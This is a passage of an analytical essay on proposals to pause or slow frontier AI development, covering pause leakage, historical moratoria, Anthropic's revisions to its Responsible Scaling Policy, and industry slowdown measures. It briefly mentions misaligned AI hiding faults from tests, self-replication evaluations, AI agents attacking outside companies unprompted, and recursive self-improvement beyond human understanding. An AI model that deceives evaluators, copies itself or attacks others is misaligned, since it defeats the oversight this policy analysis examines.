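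Plan A tries to solve this problem by making the new data centers easy to destroy if the deal collapses. Davidson doubts that governments would destroy so much of their own economies. He leans toward starting instead with a freeze on the supply of chips, while letting software improve slowly. If that went badly, governments could add chips later, whereas few would agree to scrap data centers they had already built. But software leaks to secret projects more easily than chips do, and better software may produce models whose reasoning people cannot read, which would make them harder to check. He isn't sure which approach is safer, but he is sympathetic to Plan A overall.

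### Work moves to less careful people

A national ban can also move AI development elsewhere. Belrose expected the least safety-conscious researchers to join companies in countries without a ban, and many could do so from home. Governments outside the ban would compete to attract them. Barnett compares this to tax havens. Most governments would like a high minimum tax on capital, but any one country can gain by charging less, and years of negotiation have not stopped this. He expects the rewards for becoming an AI haven to be much larger than those for becoming a tax haven.

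Bostrom fears that exempting national security from a pause would push AI development from companies into the armed forces, where developers would concentrate more on destructive uses and the public would see less of their work. The exemption might also make it easier for a small group to use AI to seize power.

Karnofsky fears that loose rules could make things worse even if no one moves. If the rules depend on honesty, the people most worried about AI will obey them while the least worried will not. Less work would then go into protective measures for each unit of progress in capabilities. He saw the same problem in his thought experiment about all the worried people leaving the industry.

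But chips are much harder to move than researchers. Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of an 80,000 Hours interview with Kokotajlo gives an estimate that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centers that countries could declare to each other. A team that moved abroad would need one of these data centers in a country that allowed the work. Kokotajlo also thinks Chinese progress largely builds on American progress, so slowing the United States would slow China as well. If so, a national pause could slow the whole world even if some of the work moved.

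Supporters of a pause reply more broadly that gaps in a pause are reasons to improve it. They are not asking for a ban that leaves out chips, algorithms and half the world, and each gap shows what the law should cover. Similarly, a badly written pollution law is not a reason to permit pollution. This is a good answer to anyone who opposes pausing in principle, but it is less persuasive against Karnofsky, because he would support the better pause and doubts that campaigners would get it.

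Even so, he does not seem to judge a pause only by its gaps in coverage. He would probably have welcomed the US law and thought the executive order would be bad, though both left companies free to improve chips and algorithms and so would have created an overhang. He preferred the law because he expected it to last and hoped it would show other countries how serious the threat was. He also thought at least somebody should be campaigning, partly to find out how far the public could be mobilized and what sort of partial victory was likely.

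### The lead is spent for nothing

Kokotajlo estimates that the United States leads China by about six months. Suppose the United States stops for four months and hopes China will do the same. If Chinese developers continue at full speed, the lead shrinks to two months. If half their progress depends on copying American work, it shrinks to four months. The United States then gives up and resumes, with a smaller lead to use when its models become really dangerous.

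Losing a lead by pausing early is serious only if extra time will be more useful later than it is now. Bostrom thinks a pause does the most good just before deployment. If he is right, a country should save its lead for that point instead of using it to pause work on weaker models. But he also thinks a pause by the leader has an advantage over one that a government imposes, because the leader's pause needs no enforcement and ends when a competitor catches up.

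A failed attempt at a pause could also change what each side expects of the other. In the trust game, a state slows down only if it thinks its rival probably will too, so a pause that China ignored would make the next American president less willing to try again. Bostrom adds that a loud campaign might persuade governments that AI is even more strategically important than they had thought, and make them race harder.

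Kokotajlo has moved in the other direction and now thinks China is more likely to agree to a deal if the United States has already put a good version of the rules into effect at home. In *AI 2040*, the US government does almost nothing important until it has a deal with China, which he told Lawfare was possibly a mistake. Americans also have reasons to want such rules whatever China does. If he is right, a country that slows down first may get a deal started. It could limit its losses by announcing in advance when it would resume if no other country followed.

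### A pause that comes too early

A pause could also do harm even if it went smoothly. If six months passed without a disaster, the public might decide that the warnings were exaggerated. Karnofsky worried that people would feel the campaigners had "cried wolf", and Bostrom put this risk first on his list. If people will put up with only one pause, the world should save it for the models where it matters most.

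Grace disputes the idea that there is a fixed supply of willingness to pause. She thinks pausing once would make a second pause much easier, because governments would already have the inspectors and legal powers, and people who now believe nobody can stop technology would have seen it stop. She also doubts that anyone could stop at exactly the right moment, because a pause takes time to organize and companies would be building more dangerous models in the meantime. Others add that the more the economy depends on AI, the harder it will be to pause its development.

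The Covid-19 pandemic offers some support for both sides. Governments learned to develop and distribute vaccines very quickly, but many people became more hostile to lockdowns after living through them. A pause in AI research would interfere much less with daily life than lockdowns did. It might still be unpopular if it caused a stock market crash, which is a real possibility because so much of the market depends on AI.

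The danger of looking foolish was probably greater in 2023 than it is now. If Amodei is right that researchers could learn little from the models of 2023, a pause then would have ended with little to show the public. By the summer of 2026, AI agents had attacked outside companies without being told to. After the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, Kokotajlo raised his probability of something like Plan A from 15% to 18% and lowered his probability that the United States would simply race from 30% to 20%. These are one forecaster's estimates, but they suggest that political will depends more on events than on how much of it people have already used.

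### A pause that ends on weak safeguards

Someone also has to decide when it is safe to resume. Karnofsky feared that governments would accept protective measures that looked good but were inadequate. This danger is greater with AI because, as Kokotajlo points out, a misaligned system may hide its faults from tests until it no longer needs to.

Even honest tests could leave a lot of risk. In one of Bostrom's models, an AI system's chance of failing each test equals its chance of causing a catastrophe. A system with an 80% risk would pass three tests less than 1% of the time, while a system with a 20% risk would pass 51% of the time and one with a 10% risk 73% of the time. Three tests would therefore catch most of the highest-risk systems but would not reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. A government eager to resume development could cite three passes and still be wrong about the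 risk by a factor of two.

Belrose expected that a pause would have to end before developers in countries outside it caught up. She also expected the decision to end it to become a partisan fight with little connection to the state of safety research. A rule that let developers resume only after meeting published conditions would hold up better under this pressure than a fixed date, though politicians could still weaken the conditions.

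Belrose had another reason to expect little from the time gained. She thinks researchers make progress on alignment by trying ideas on real models and correcting what goes wrong. Before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, they had no such models and relied mostly on theory, and she thinks they achieved very little. A pause at the level of GPT-4 would have restricted them to a model that she thought developers could already align fairly well.

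That argument is weaker now than it was in 2023. If a pause began today, researchers would have models that carry out long tasks alone, find flaws in software and sometimes misbehave in ways their developers did not expect. They could spend the pause finding out why the models misbehave, and could use the same models to help run the experiments. Nobody knows how long it would take them to learn most of what they can from these models.

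Kokotajlo thinks a pause of a few months would be much too short. He expects developers to have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence and perhaps restart some training runs with a different design. But he also told 80,000 Hours that even ten years would probably not be enough if only people did the research. He puts more hope in aligned AIs that do research and think 100 times as fast as people, which might never exist if AI development stopped completely at today's level.

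### A pause that never ends

Other critics fear that a pause would last too long. During the 2023 debate on the EA Forum, Barnett estimated a 10% to 50% chance that a legal restriction with no fixed end date would delay advanced AI by more than ten years. Governments might ban AI outright, set safety requirements that no company could meet, or extend a ban meant to be temporary. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, for example, Germany's three-month halt to some nuclear reactors became part of a complete phase-out.

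He thought a temporary pause would tend to become permanent. If developers had to prove that an AI was not hiding its intentions, they might not manage it for decades. Because of the overhang, each year of waiting would also increase the jump in capabilities that governments feared would follow if they lifted the pause. Bostrom makes a psychological version of the argument, comparing the delay to people who have decided to swim but stand at the edge of the cold water and keep putting it off.

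A long pause would also become harder to enforce. Barnett estimated in 2023 that the computing power needed to train a human-level AI might eventually cost only about $1 million at that year's prices. The price of computing has halved every two or three years since 1945. Even if an international ban made chips ten times as expensive, continued improvements could cancel that out within about a decade. He concluded that a pause lasting more than a few decades would probably require a global police state. He would accept even a police state if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent, but he did not think the evidence showed this.

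Governments already restrict nuclear material and chemical weapons without running police states, and supporters of a pause argue that large data centers are no harder to monitor. This is a strong reply as long as dangerous AI needs large data centers. Barnett's price calculation is about what happens once it no longer does.

The fears that a pause would leak and that it would last forever are compatible because they concern different kinds of pause. Developers would get around a loose national ban, while a strict worldwide one might be impossible to end. Belrose holds both views, and thinks a global pause is unlikely and would do more harm than good. To answer her, a supporter of a pause needs a design that is strict enough to hold and has a believable way to end.

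### How long do agreements last?

Plan A's designers share some of these worries about a long standstill. They want to slow AI down greatly, but they would let it advance under supervision in the early 2030s. Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) says the biggest risk of going too slowly is that the deal falls apart. He cites the START and New START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, and the 2015 agreement that restricted Iran's nuclear program. If nothing has changed when an AI agreement collapses, the race resumes.

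The arithmetic is simple. If a deal has a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it has about a 60% chance of lasting ten years but only a 21% chance of lasting thirty. The 5% is only an illustration, and the record of past pauses and agreements is mixed:

| Pause or agreement | How long it held | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Voluntary halt to some genetic engineering experiments | July 1974 to February 1975 | Scientists agreed on safety rules and resumed |
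| Nuclear test moratorium (United States, Britain, Soviet Union) | Late 1958 to September 1961 | The Soviet Union resumed testing, and the United States followed. A partial ban came in 1963 |
| START and New START | 1994 to 2026, with a 14-month gap from 2009 | Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and New START expired in 2026 |
| US funding pause on experiments that could make some viruses more dangerous | October 2014 to December 2017 | Funding resumed with extra review. The government paused some of it again in 2025 |
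| Iran nuclear deal | January 2016 to May 2018 | The United States withdrew, and Iran began breaking the limits in 2019 |

These cases are too few to give a reliable average. They do suggest that if rival governments can check on each other, they can keep an agreement going for decades, which is longer than Plan A needs. The two research pauses ended with safety rules in place, but the pauses covered narrow fields with little money at stake.

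New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, compared with 6,000 under START, so both countries had far fewer weapons ready to use when the limits expired than when they took effect. Iran, by contrast, enriched uranium to 60% after its nuclear deal broke down, well above the level it had reached before the deal. An AI pause that let chips pile up would be more like the Iran deal, because the parties could race faster after it failed than before it started.

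The nuclear test moratorium is the closest match to the failed pause that worries Karnofsky. France had not joined and tested its first bomb in 1960. When the Soviet Union resumed testing, it quickly carried out dozens of tests, including the largest man-made explosion ever. But less than two years later, the three governments that had stopped in 1958 signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and it is still in force. The Cuban missile crisis probably did a lot to bring about the treaty. Still, the collapse of the first pause did not end the governments' willingness to try again, which is some evidence for Grace's view.

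### Hidden chips and cheaper computing

The second reason not to stand still during a pause is that someone will probably cheat. Alexander reports an estimate that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips. The AI Futures Project calculates that if China hid the other 1.5% of its chips, a secret project would need more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion.

Kokotajlo's guess about computing power roughly implies that a secret project with 1.5% of the chips would take about seven years to do research that an open project with all of them could finish in one. With the factor of five that Davidson uses, it would take about 19 years. Published research could speed up the secret project. The team says in *Additional research for Plan A* that its members had different intuitions about secret projects and that it remains substantially uncertain.

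During a pause, a secret project gets closer every year to overtaking everyone else. If the open projects keep advancing, the secret project has to catch up with a small fraction of their chips. For the same reason, Alexander argues that governments should not wait until somebody can train dangerous AI on hardware like a university's, because inspectors could no longer find every machine that mattered.

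These are arguments against waiting for decades, but they do not rule out stopping. Plan A includes a halt in the mid-2030s, when AI systems reach the level of the best human experts, and Rodriguez and Cox note that the halt could continue indefinitely if researchers had not solved alignment. Plan A could also collapse, and it would leave far more chips in the world than a shutdown that stopped chip production. Kokotajlo wrote in the discussion of *AI 2040* that a full shutdown "might even be better than Plan A".

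Soares, whom Mowshowitz quotes, doubts that Plan A would work as written. He expects people and AI systems working together on alignment to settle on wrong answers, and thinks the honest conclusion would be to back away from superintelligence built with anything like today's methods. But he thinks that trying Plan A, a partial slowdown, might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to shut development down completely. Karnofsky, by contrast, feared in 2023 that a campaign for a full pause would produce only a partial one.

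## Do promises to stop at a danger line survive competition?

In 2023, Karnofsky put his effort into conditional pauses because he feared a partial pause. Under a conditional pause, a developer continues for now but stops if a model reaches a stated danger line, such as being able to help an amateur build a biological weapon, before the safeguards for that ability are ready.

Supporters thought far more people could accept a promise to stop at a danger line than an immediate pause. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% can both agree that nobody should build a system that tests show to be very dangerous. Companies would not have to stop anything they were already doing. Karnofsky hoped this wider agreement would lead to well-designed regulation. A later pause would also let researchers study stronger models, and clearer evidence of danger might persuade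 governments to make it last longer.

When Anthropic (2023) announced its Responsible Scaling Policy, it argued that the policy gives a company an incentive to solve safety problems, because the company has to solve them before it can train its next model. Anthropic also said the company can use its newest permitted models to help.

A conditional pause is harder to explain and easier to game than a ban on training anything bigger than GPT-4. It also depends on tests that might miss the danger.

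Under the policy, which Anthropic (2023) published the same day, the company would test a model every three months and whenever its *effective compute*, which counts better algorithms as well as more computing power, had grown fourfold. It aimed to set the tests to trigger at about a sixth of the dangerous level, so a model that just missed the trigger could grow fourfold before the next test and still be below that level. One set of tests looked for early signs that a model could copy itself and survive without human help. A model would trigger them by passing half the tasks, and one success in ten attempts counted as passing a task.

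If a model triggered a test and the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would stop training and check whether the test had been too cautious. Unless it had been, training would stay paused until the safeguards were in place. If a model had already crossed the line, Anthropic would lock down the model's weights and consider deleting them. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause.

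### The escape clause

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, developed the idea of such policies with Karnofsky's help. It saw that they could backfire if only cautious developers stopped. In an introductory post that Karnofsky quotes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, METR suggested an escape clause that would let a developer cross its own danger line if it believed that its rivals were creating unacceptable risks and it had exhausted other ways of preventing them, including intensive lobbying for regulation.

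To carry on, the developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the government that it was using the clause and that its own work was no longer safe. It would also keep testing its models and work with governments on limits that covered every developer, including itself.

Anthropic's 2023 policy had a much narrower exception. It allowed looser rules only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic added in a footnote that other companies' dangerous models did not make it acceptable for its own models to be dangerous.

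The exception was broader in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). Under its seventeenth footnote, Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed a danger line without equivalent safeguards, or was about to. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. The policy's summary did not mention this exception and still called the policy a "public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

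### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on February 24, 2026, and dropped the commitment to pause. Anthropic then revised the policy four times in less than five months, and none restored the commitment. The table compares the two earlier versions with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8 and has the same structure as version 3.0.

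| | Version 1.0 (2023) | Version 2.2 (2025) | Version 3.4 (2026) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Safeguards are not ready** | Anthropic will "pause the scaling" or delay release | Anthropic will use temporary measures, or withdraw or delete the model if they are not enough. It will train nothing as capable until security is ready | Anthropic will publish its view of the risk and explain whether the benefits justify it |
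| **Rivals are less careful** | No exception short of an "extreme emergency" | Anthropic may lower its requirements | Anthropic recommends stronger safeguards for everyone but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally" |
| **Security against theft by states** | Sketched as a likely future requirement | Required once AI dramatically speeds up AI progress | Recommended for the whole industry |

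Anthropic replaced the commitment partly with recommendations for the whole industry. The recommendations cover four levels of AI capability or use and describe what a frontier developer should be able to show at each. For example, once AI can dramatically speed up AI research, a developer should make a strong argument that even a hostile state could not cause a catastrophe by stealing the model, and should show that its own chief executive could not misuse the model. Anthropic's own plan for that point is more modest. The company would run research projects on unusually strong security, keep records of all its critical development work and test its models' behavior systematically.

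Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The reports cover public models and some that only its staff use, and must explain why the company thinks the benefits justify the risks. If Anthropic judges that the industry is creating a high risk and defends its work partly by pointing to its rivals, it must compare its safeguards with theirs and describe what it has done to win regulation. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that advises on the policy, must both approve. This preserves part of METR's idea, because the company still has to admit the danger, but it can carry on without breaking a promise.

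Finally, Anthropic grades itself on the public, nonbinding goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. By April 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had met two of them by starting the security research projects and finishing an internal report on how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards.

Anthropic still says it would delay development in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research:

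- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It would delay until it could make a strong argument that the risk was contained, or until it no longer had a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument for its safety. It would delay until it had matched their precautions.

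Anthropic would stop if its lead let it do so safely or if everyone else was being careful. Neither commitment applies if one careless rival is close behind, so Anthropic promises nothing against the committed rival of the earlier games. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organization GovAI, describes the change as a new starting point. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if others did less. Now it starts from weaker ones and will raise them if others do more or if it has a clear lead.

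A model counts as "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also counts if AI doubles the pace of progress compared with both the rate Anthropic would expect without much AI help and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without it. If computing power and better algorithms each normally bring a threefold gain in a year, or ninefold together, doubling the pace means two years' progress in one, an 81-fold gain. The July revision added that a constant overall pace would not count, even if AI was making up for a slowdown from other causes. Amodei's claim that progress had become drastically faster since the summer of 2026 could mean that Anthropic is near the line or has already crossed it, but the company concedes that it has found the threshold hard to define.

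The April revision clarified that Anthropic may still pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate. In November 2026, the company delayed training its next model by six weeks.

### Why Karnofsky wanted the change

Karnofsky had pushed for the rewrite since February 2025, mainly because of the grey zone in which a company can neither show that risk is low nor convince others that it is high. METR's escape clause assumed a single danger line, which a company would reach early enough to prevent harm and late enough for governments to take its warning seriously. But under version 2.2, Anthropic had to act as though a model had crossed the line as soon as it could not show otherwise. It might therefore have to stop years before it had evidence that would persuade anyone else.

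The biology case, with its inconclusive trial, was one example. Another came two weeks before the rewrite, when Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not yet crossed one of the policy's danger lines, the ability to fully replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. But the company said that ruling this out was becoming harder and relied on more subjective judgments than it would like.

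Karnofsky also thought the promise distorted those judgments. Employees assessing a model knew that putting it over one of the higher lines could force the company to stop, which might do it great damage with little visible benefit to the public. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track, though he does not think Anthropic made unreasonable calls. He was arguing for the change, but his account is also embarrassing to his own employer.

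Anthropic also had targets it could not meet, above all protecting its model weights from the most capable states. Its effort to stop jailbreaks had shown that a hard but achievable goal could get many departments working together. Work on the next set of safeguards lacked that urgency because the goals were vague and daunting. Staff could try approaches that were unlikely to succeed, or make small improvements and hope that the deadline came late. Karnofsky compares this to running five kilometers, which he would do faster if he aimed for a personal record rather than a world record.

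Finally, he expected that pausing alone in the politics of early 2026 would make Anthropic look "deluded and over-alarmist" and make it easier for rivals to raise money and hire. He also thinks an offer to end the race without a winner is most credible when it comes from the leader. If Anthropic fell behind, its rivals would have less reason to accept rules that stopped them from winning.

Anthropic could have kept the promise and used the escape clause when needed. Karnofsky thought that would teach other companies that they could drop a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient without anyone reacting. He preferred to change the promise openly and early.

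### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Habryka says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, as Odysseus had himself tied so he could not steer toward the Sirens. He says they told him this when he complained that Anthropic was pushing AI capabilities forward, and that they told him to hold the company to its thresholds. One of these exchanges, with the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, was public.

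Hubinger replied that he had been correcting someone who thought the policy was unclear about when Anthropic would pause, not discussing whether the policy could change. He added that the plan always depended on regulation following, which he now considers extremely unlikely. Habryka answered that if the privacy policy of his site, LessWrong, promised never to give users' private messages to outsiders, and he then changed the policy and handed them over, nobody would accept that he had merely described the policy as it stood at the time.

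Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. But he says the policy always allowed revision, and that he would have predicted fundamental changes to any framework that new. In 2023 he presented conditional commitments mainly as a route to regulation, and he discussed escape clauses. Habryka agrees that Karnofsky was consistent and directs the complaint at others in the company.

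Another commenter on Karnofsky's post said people had made career decisions because of the promise. Karnofsky thinks there is probably some truth in this but has seen few specifics about who promised what to whom. Most of the evidence is in private conversations, so outsiders cannot measure how many people relied on the promise. Both sides can find support in the written policy, because it included the exception but Anthropic's own summary left it out.

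Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, thinks Anthropic broke promises that people relied on, and that this will make it harder for companies and governments to trust one another's commitments. He also thinks Anthropic was right to admit it in advance, and he does not argue that the company should pause just because it said it would. His complaint is that a company should say plainly when a commitment depends on what others do. He fears that a more reckless rival will now serve as an excuse for going ahead at almost any level of risk.

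Williams and Freund reached a similar view from a less hostile starting point. They disliked the change at first, then concluded that honesty was better than keeping a commitment Anthropic would not follow. They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible warning, and a report that admits the danger but defends the release will not get the same reaction. They also say that if Anthropic believes only collective action can solve the problem, it should lobby harder for strong regulation.

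### Was this predictable?

Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote after the change that he had never had the "faintest, tiniest credence" in the policy, and asked readers to notice how often his cynicism turned out to be right. Another LessWrong user looked for a public prediction by Yudkowsky that the policy was empty and found none. Habryka remembered Yudkowsky making several such predictions to Anthropic staff at a 2024 event.

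Habryka says he warned people that Anthropic would change its requirement for protecting models from state hackers before having to meet it. Williams and Freund had also thought it unlikely that Anthropic would really pause.

A voluntary promise to stop affects a company's choice only if breaking it would hurt the company more than keeping it. As models become more valuable and rivals get closer, the company loses more by stopping, while breaking the promise mostly brings embarrassment, which the company can reduce by changing the policy early. Such promises are therefore weakest when the danger is greatest. Karnofsky says he does not believe such a policy will make any frontier developer stop unilaterally for a significant time.

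The commenter who raised career decisions argued that if the prospect of a pause tempted staff to understate the danger, as Karnofsky had described, then the company was not fit to govern itself, and removing the promise to pause left it free to release unsafe models. Karnofsky replied that people feel pressure in any organization, for instance to avoid admitting mistakes, and that a flexible policy is not necessarily more reckless. He is probably right that staff can write more honestly when an honest answer does not automatically stop the company. But some pressure will remain, because reporting that a product is dangerous can still drive away customers and attract regulators.

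Habryka thinks investing so much in conditional commitments was the larger mistake. He estimated that about 60% of the talent and money in AI safety went into such plans and the tests they needed. He thinks more people should have been telling policymakers that AI was already moving too fast. He later conceded that he had overstated how much of the work at Anthropic the policy had driven, and put it at 15% to 20%. He wants people to work instead on measures that would slow AI immediately, such as legal liability for harm or limits on building data centers.

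Karnofsky answered that governments had shown even less interest in slowing AI immediately. He thought testing for dangerous abilities and adding matching safeguards had changed what companies did and made new laws possible. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies with similar frameworks, and say these frameworks helped shape laws in California, New York and the European Union. Testing models and publishing the results has spread, but the best-known advocate of this practice has abandoned the promise to stop. The record supports using conditional policies to get safeguards built, but gives little reason to rely on them for a pause.

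### When would they stop alone?

Karnofsky thinks a lone pause could be right in some plausible future circumstances, both for its consequences and for other moral reasons. He has written a private document describing those circumstances and said in February 2026 that he might adapt it for publication. Habryka, who suspects that the ideal time has already passed, urged him to make it public.

Karnofsky said the decision to pause would depend heavily on the political environment, the evidence a company could present, and who would find it convincing. He has very little confidence that anyone could turn these into precise conditions in advance. He is more definite that the pause should not be automatic when a company first comes to believe its systems are dangerous, because the company probably could not yet convince others.

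By Karnofsky's own factors, the case for a company stopping alone was probably stronger in the autumn of 2026 than when he wrote. AI agents had attacked outside companies, and the heads of several rival developers had publicly asked for a slower pace, so a company that paused would have looked less deluded. But Trump was dismissing the danger as a hoax. Without published conditions for stopping, outsiders can't tell how Karnofsky would weigh these developments against each other, or whether a company that carried on had ignored its own reasons for stopping.

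Anthropic's two written conditions are easier to examine, but an outsider still could not reliably tell whether they had been met. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to decide this itself. It would have to know what rivals had built but not released, and how good their safeguards were. The policy also does not define "significant" lead or "soon". If Anthropic concluded that a rival six months behind was too close, a critic could not show that it had broken its promise.

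Anthropic is subject to some outside review, but its chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision about the risk and any release. The company must get an independent review when a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out information that matters for judging the risk. The reviewer sees nearly everything, may publish criticism and cannot have a financial interest in the company. Since April the Trust has also been able to request a review. Anthropic asks reviewers to comment within 30 days of receiving a report, so their comments could arrive after a release.

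## Can developers slow down together without stopping?

Five months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, its chief executive signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter asking for a way to slow every developer at once. In all, 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed it, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division and a co-founder of Google DeepMind. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical tools and institutions that a deliberate slowdown would need, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

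That omission probably brought in signatures, because a person can want governments to have the option of slowing AI and still not think the time has come. Mowshowitz thinks the letter was about as strong as it could be without losing the people who signed it. An early count put the signers at 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, with xAI absent. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs Safe Superintelligence, signed but warned that the effort would work only if it was international, and that a bad version could make things worse.

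### Amodei's three steps

In his September essay, Amodei asked for the slowdown itself, citing the recent acceleration and the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. He added that milder incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and that every company should act as though the worst one had been its own.

He judges any slowdown by what people would do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of significant deception or hacking, but he calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it goes wrong. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent it on alignment. That is a rough standard for judging the proposals he and others have made since.

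His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer gives a team from an outside organization, such as METR, roughly the access an employee has. The team checks whether the company keeps its safety commitments, reports incidents and helps judge the alignment of training methods as well as finished models. Amodei compares this to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its rivals.
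- **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify that the other side complies.

The evaluators matter most for trust between companies. A report from an outsider who can see a rival's training runs is much better evidence that the rival is slowing down than its chief executive's word. In the second step, competitors who agree to hold back their products may be breaking competition law. Amodei concedes that some useful kinds of coordination would need government support.

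### What companies did in the autumn of 2026

Anthropic and then OpenAI agreed to let in outside evaluators, and Anthropic had begun working with them by November. Mowshowitz calls the commitment excellent but says it has not fully held up in practice. The companies have not given evaluators the full access an employee has, partly because they have trade secrets to protect. Evaluators who cannot see some of the research may not notice if a company breaks its promise to go slowly.

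The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September, asks for a looser version of outside checking. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it has no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, so each company can choose a lenient examiner. The companies will meet regularly to work out standards. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called the accord "morally binding", while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

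OpenAI had already slowed down by itself. In August it put a two-week pause on one kind of training for models it planned to release, while it made its research systems more secure and monitored more of what its models did. It also put its largest planned training run on hold, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, so the decision probably delayed OpenAI by weeks rather than months.

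Anthropic's main measure was to delay *pretraining* of its next model, the long first computation in which a model learns general abilities from a huge amount of data. It moved the start from November to January and may move it again. Amodei said no incident prompted the decision. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic has used the time to move dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety, security and related work, and that more than 100 other employees are following them. The company now trains sensitive models on isolated computers and has fixed more than 18,000 weaknesses in its own systems.

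Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders have to take the dates on trust, since nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. It also notes that Anthropic's October filing for its stock market listing mentioned a delay of "more than a month." A false statement there would carry legal risk, so the delay is probably real. But the filing also suggests that Anthropic had chosen the delay before the November essay made it a public example.

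Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model in research on improving later ones. Alignment, security and other safety work is exempt, and Anthropic decides what counts as safety work. Amodei calls the wait an experiment. He wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first and to let an agency extend it substantially.

The wait is meant to prevent what Amodei calls full *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI builds its successor, and that successor builds the next, without people intervening or understanding the result. He says AI cannot yet do this but may soon. He also proposes that the law require testing, embedded evaluators at every frontier company, and risk assessments before a company trains a new frontier model or starts using it internally. The law would also let the government block training or use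 that poses an unacceptable risk to the public.

### Why six weeks became two or three days

The AI Futures Project put these measures into its model of how fast AI will automate research. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives the median results:

| Measure | Status | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
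| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Adopted by Anthropic | 2–3 days for "dangerous capabilities" in general | No separate figure |
| 14-day wait | Adopted by Anthropic as an experiment | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Proposed as a law | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

The figures for the two waiting periods depend on generous assumptions. Anthropic would have to keep the 14-day wait the whole time AI is taking over research. The legal wait would have to start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model. Lifland stresses that the results are the middle of very wide ranges and thinks the model slightly understates the effect of the six-week delay.

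The six-week delay sets Anthropic back only two or three days because it postpones one training run while research continues. Staff can keep looking for better algorithms, testing them at smaller scale and improving existing models, and the big run can use whatever they have found when it starts in January. Anthropic mainly loses the help the new model would have given its researchers by arriving six weeks earlier. Losing two or three days out of 42 is the same as research going about 5% to 7% slower for six weeks.

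Amodei accepts that the continuing research will make up some of the delay, but by no means all of it. He calls six weeks "very substantial" when American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, in an essay quoted in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). He and Lifland can both be right, because a company may lose customers if its next product is six weeks late, while the date at which anybody builds dangerous AI barely moves. The delay is therefore a poor way to gain time, and the security work is a better justification for it.

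How much a pretraining delay matters also depends on where progress comes from. In November OpenAI published its record of *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text. Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the score hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from training after pretraining and from teaching models to reason at length, so delaying a pretraining run would not have held capabilities back much. But pretraining has improved greatly since GPT-5.3, so a delay may hold them back more now than it would have in 2025.

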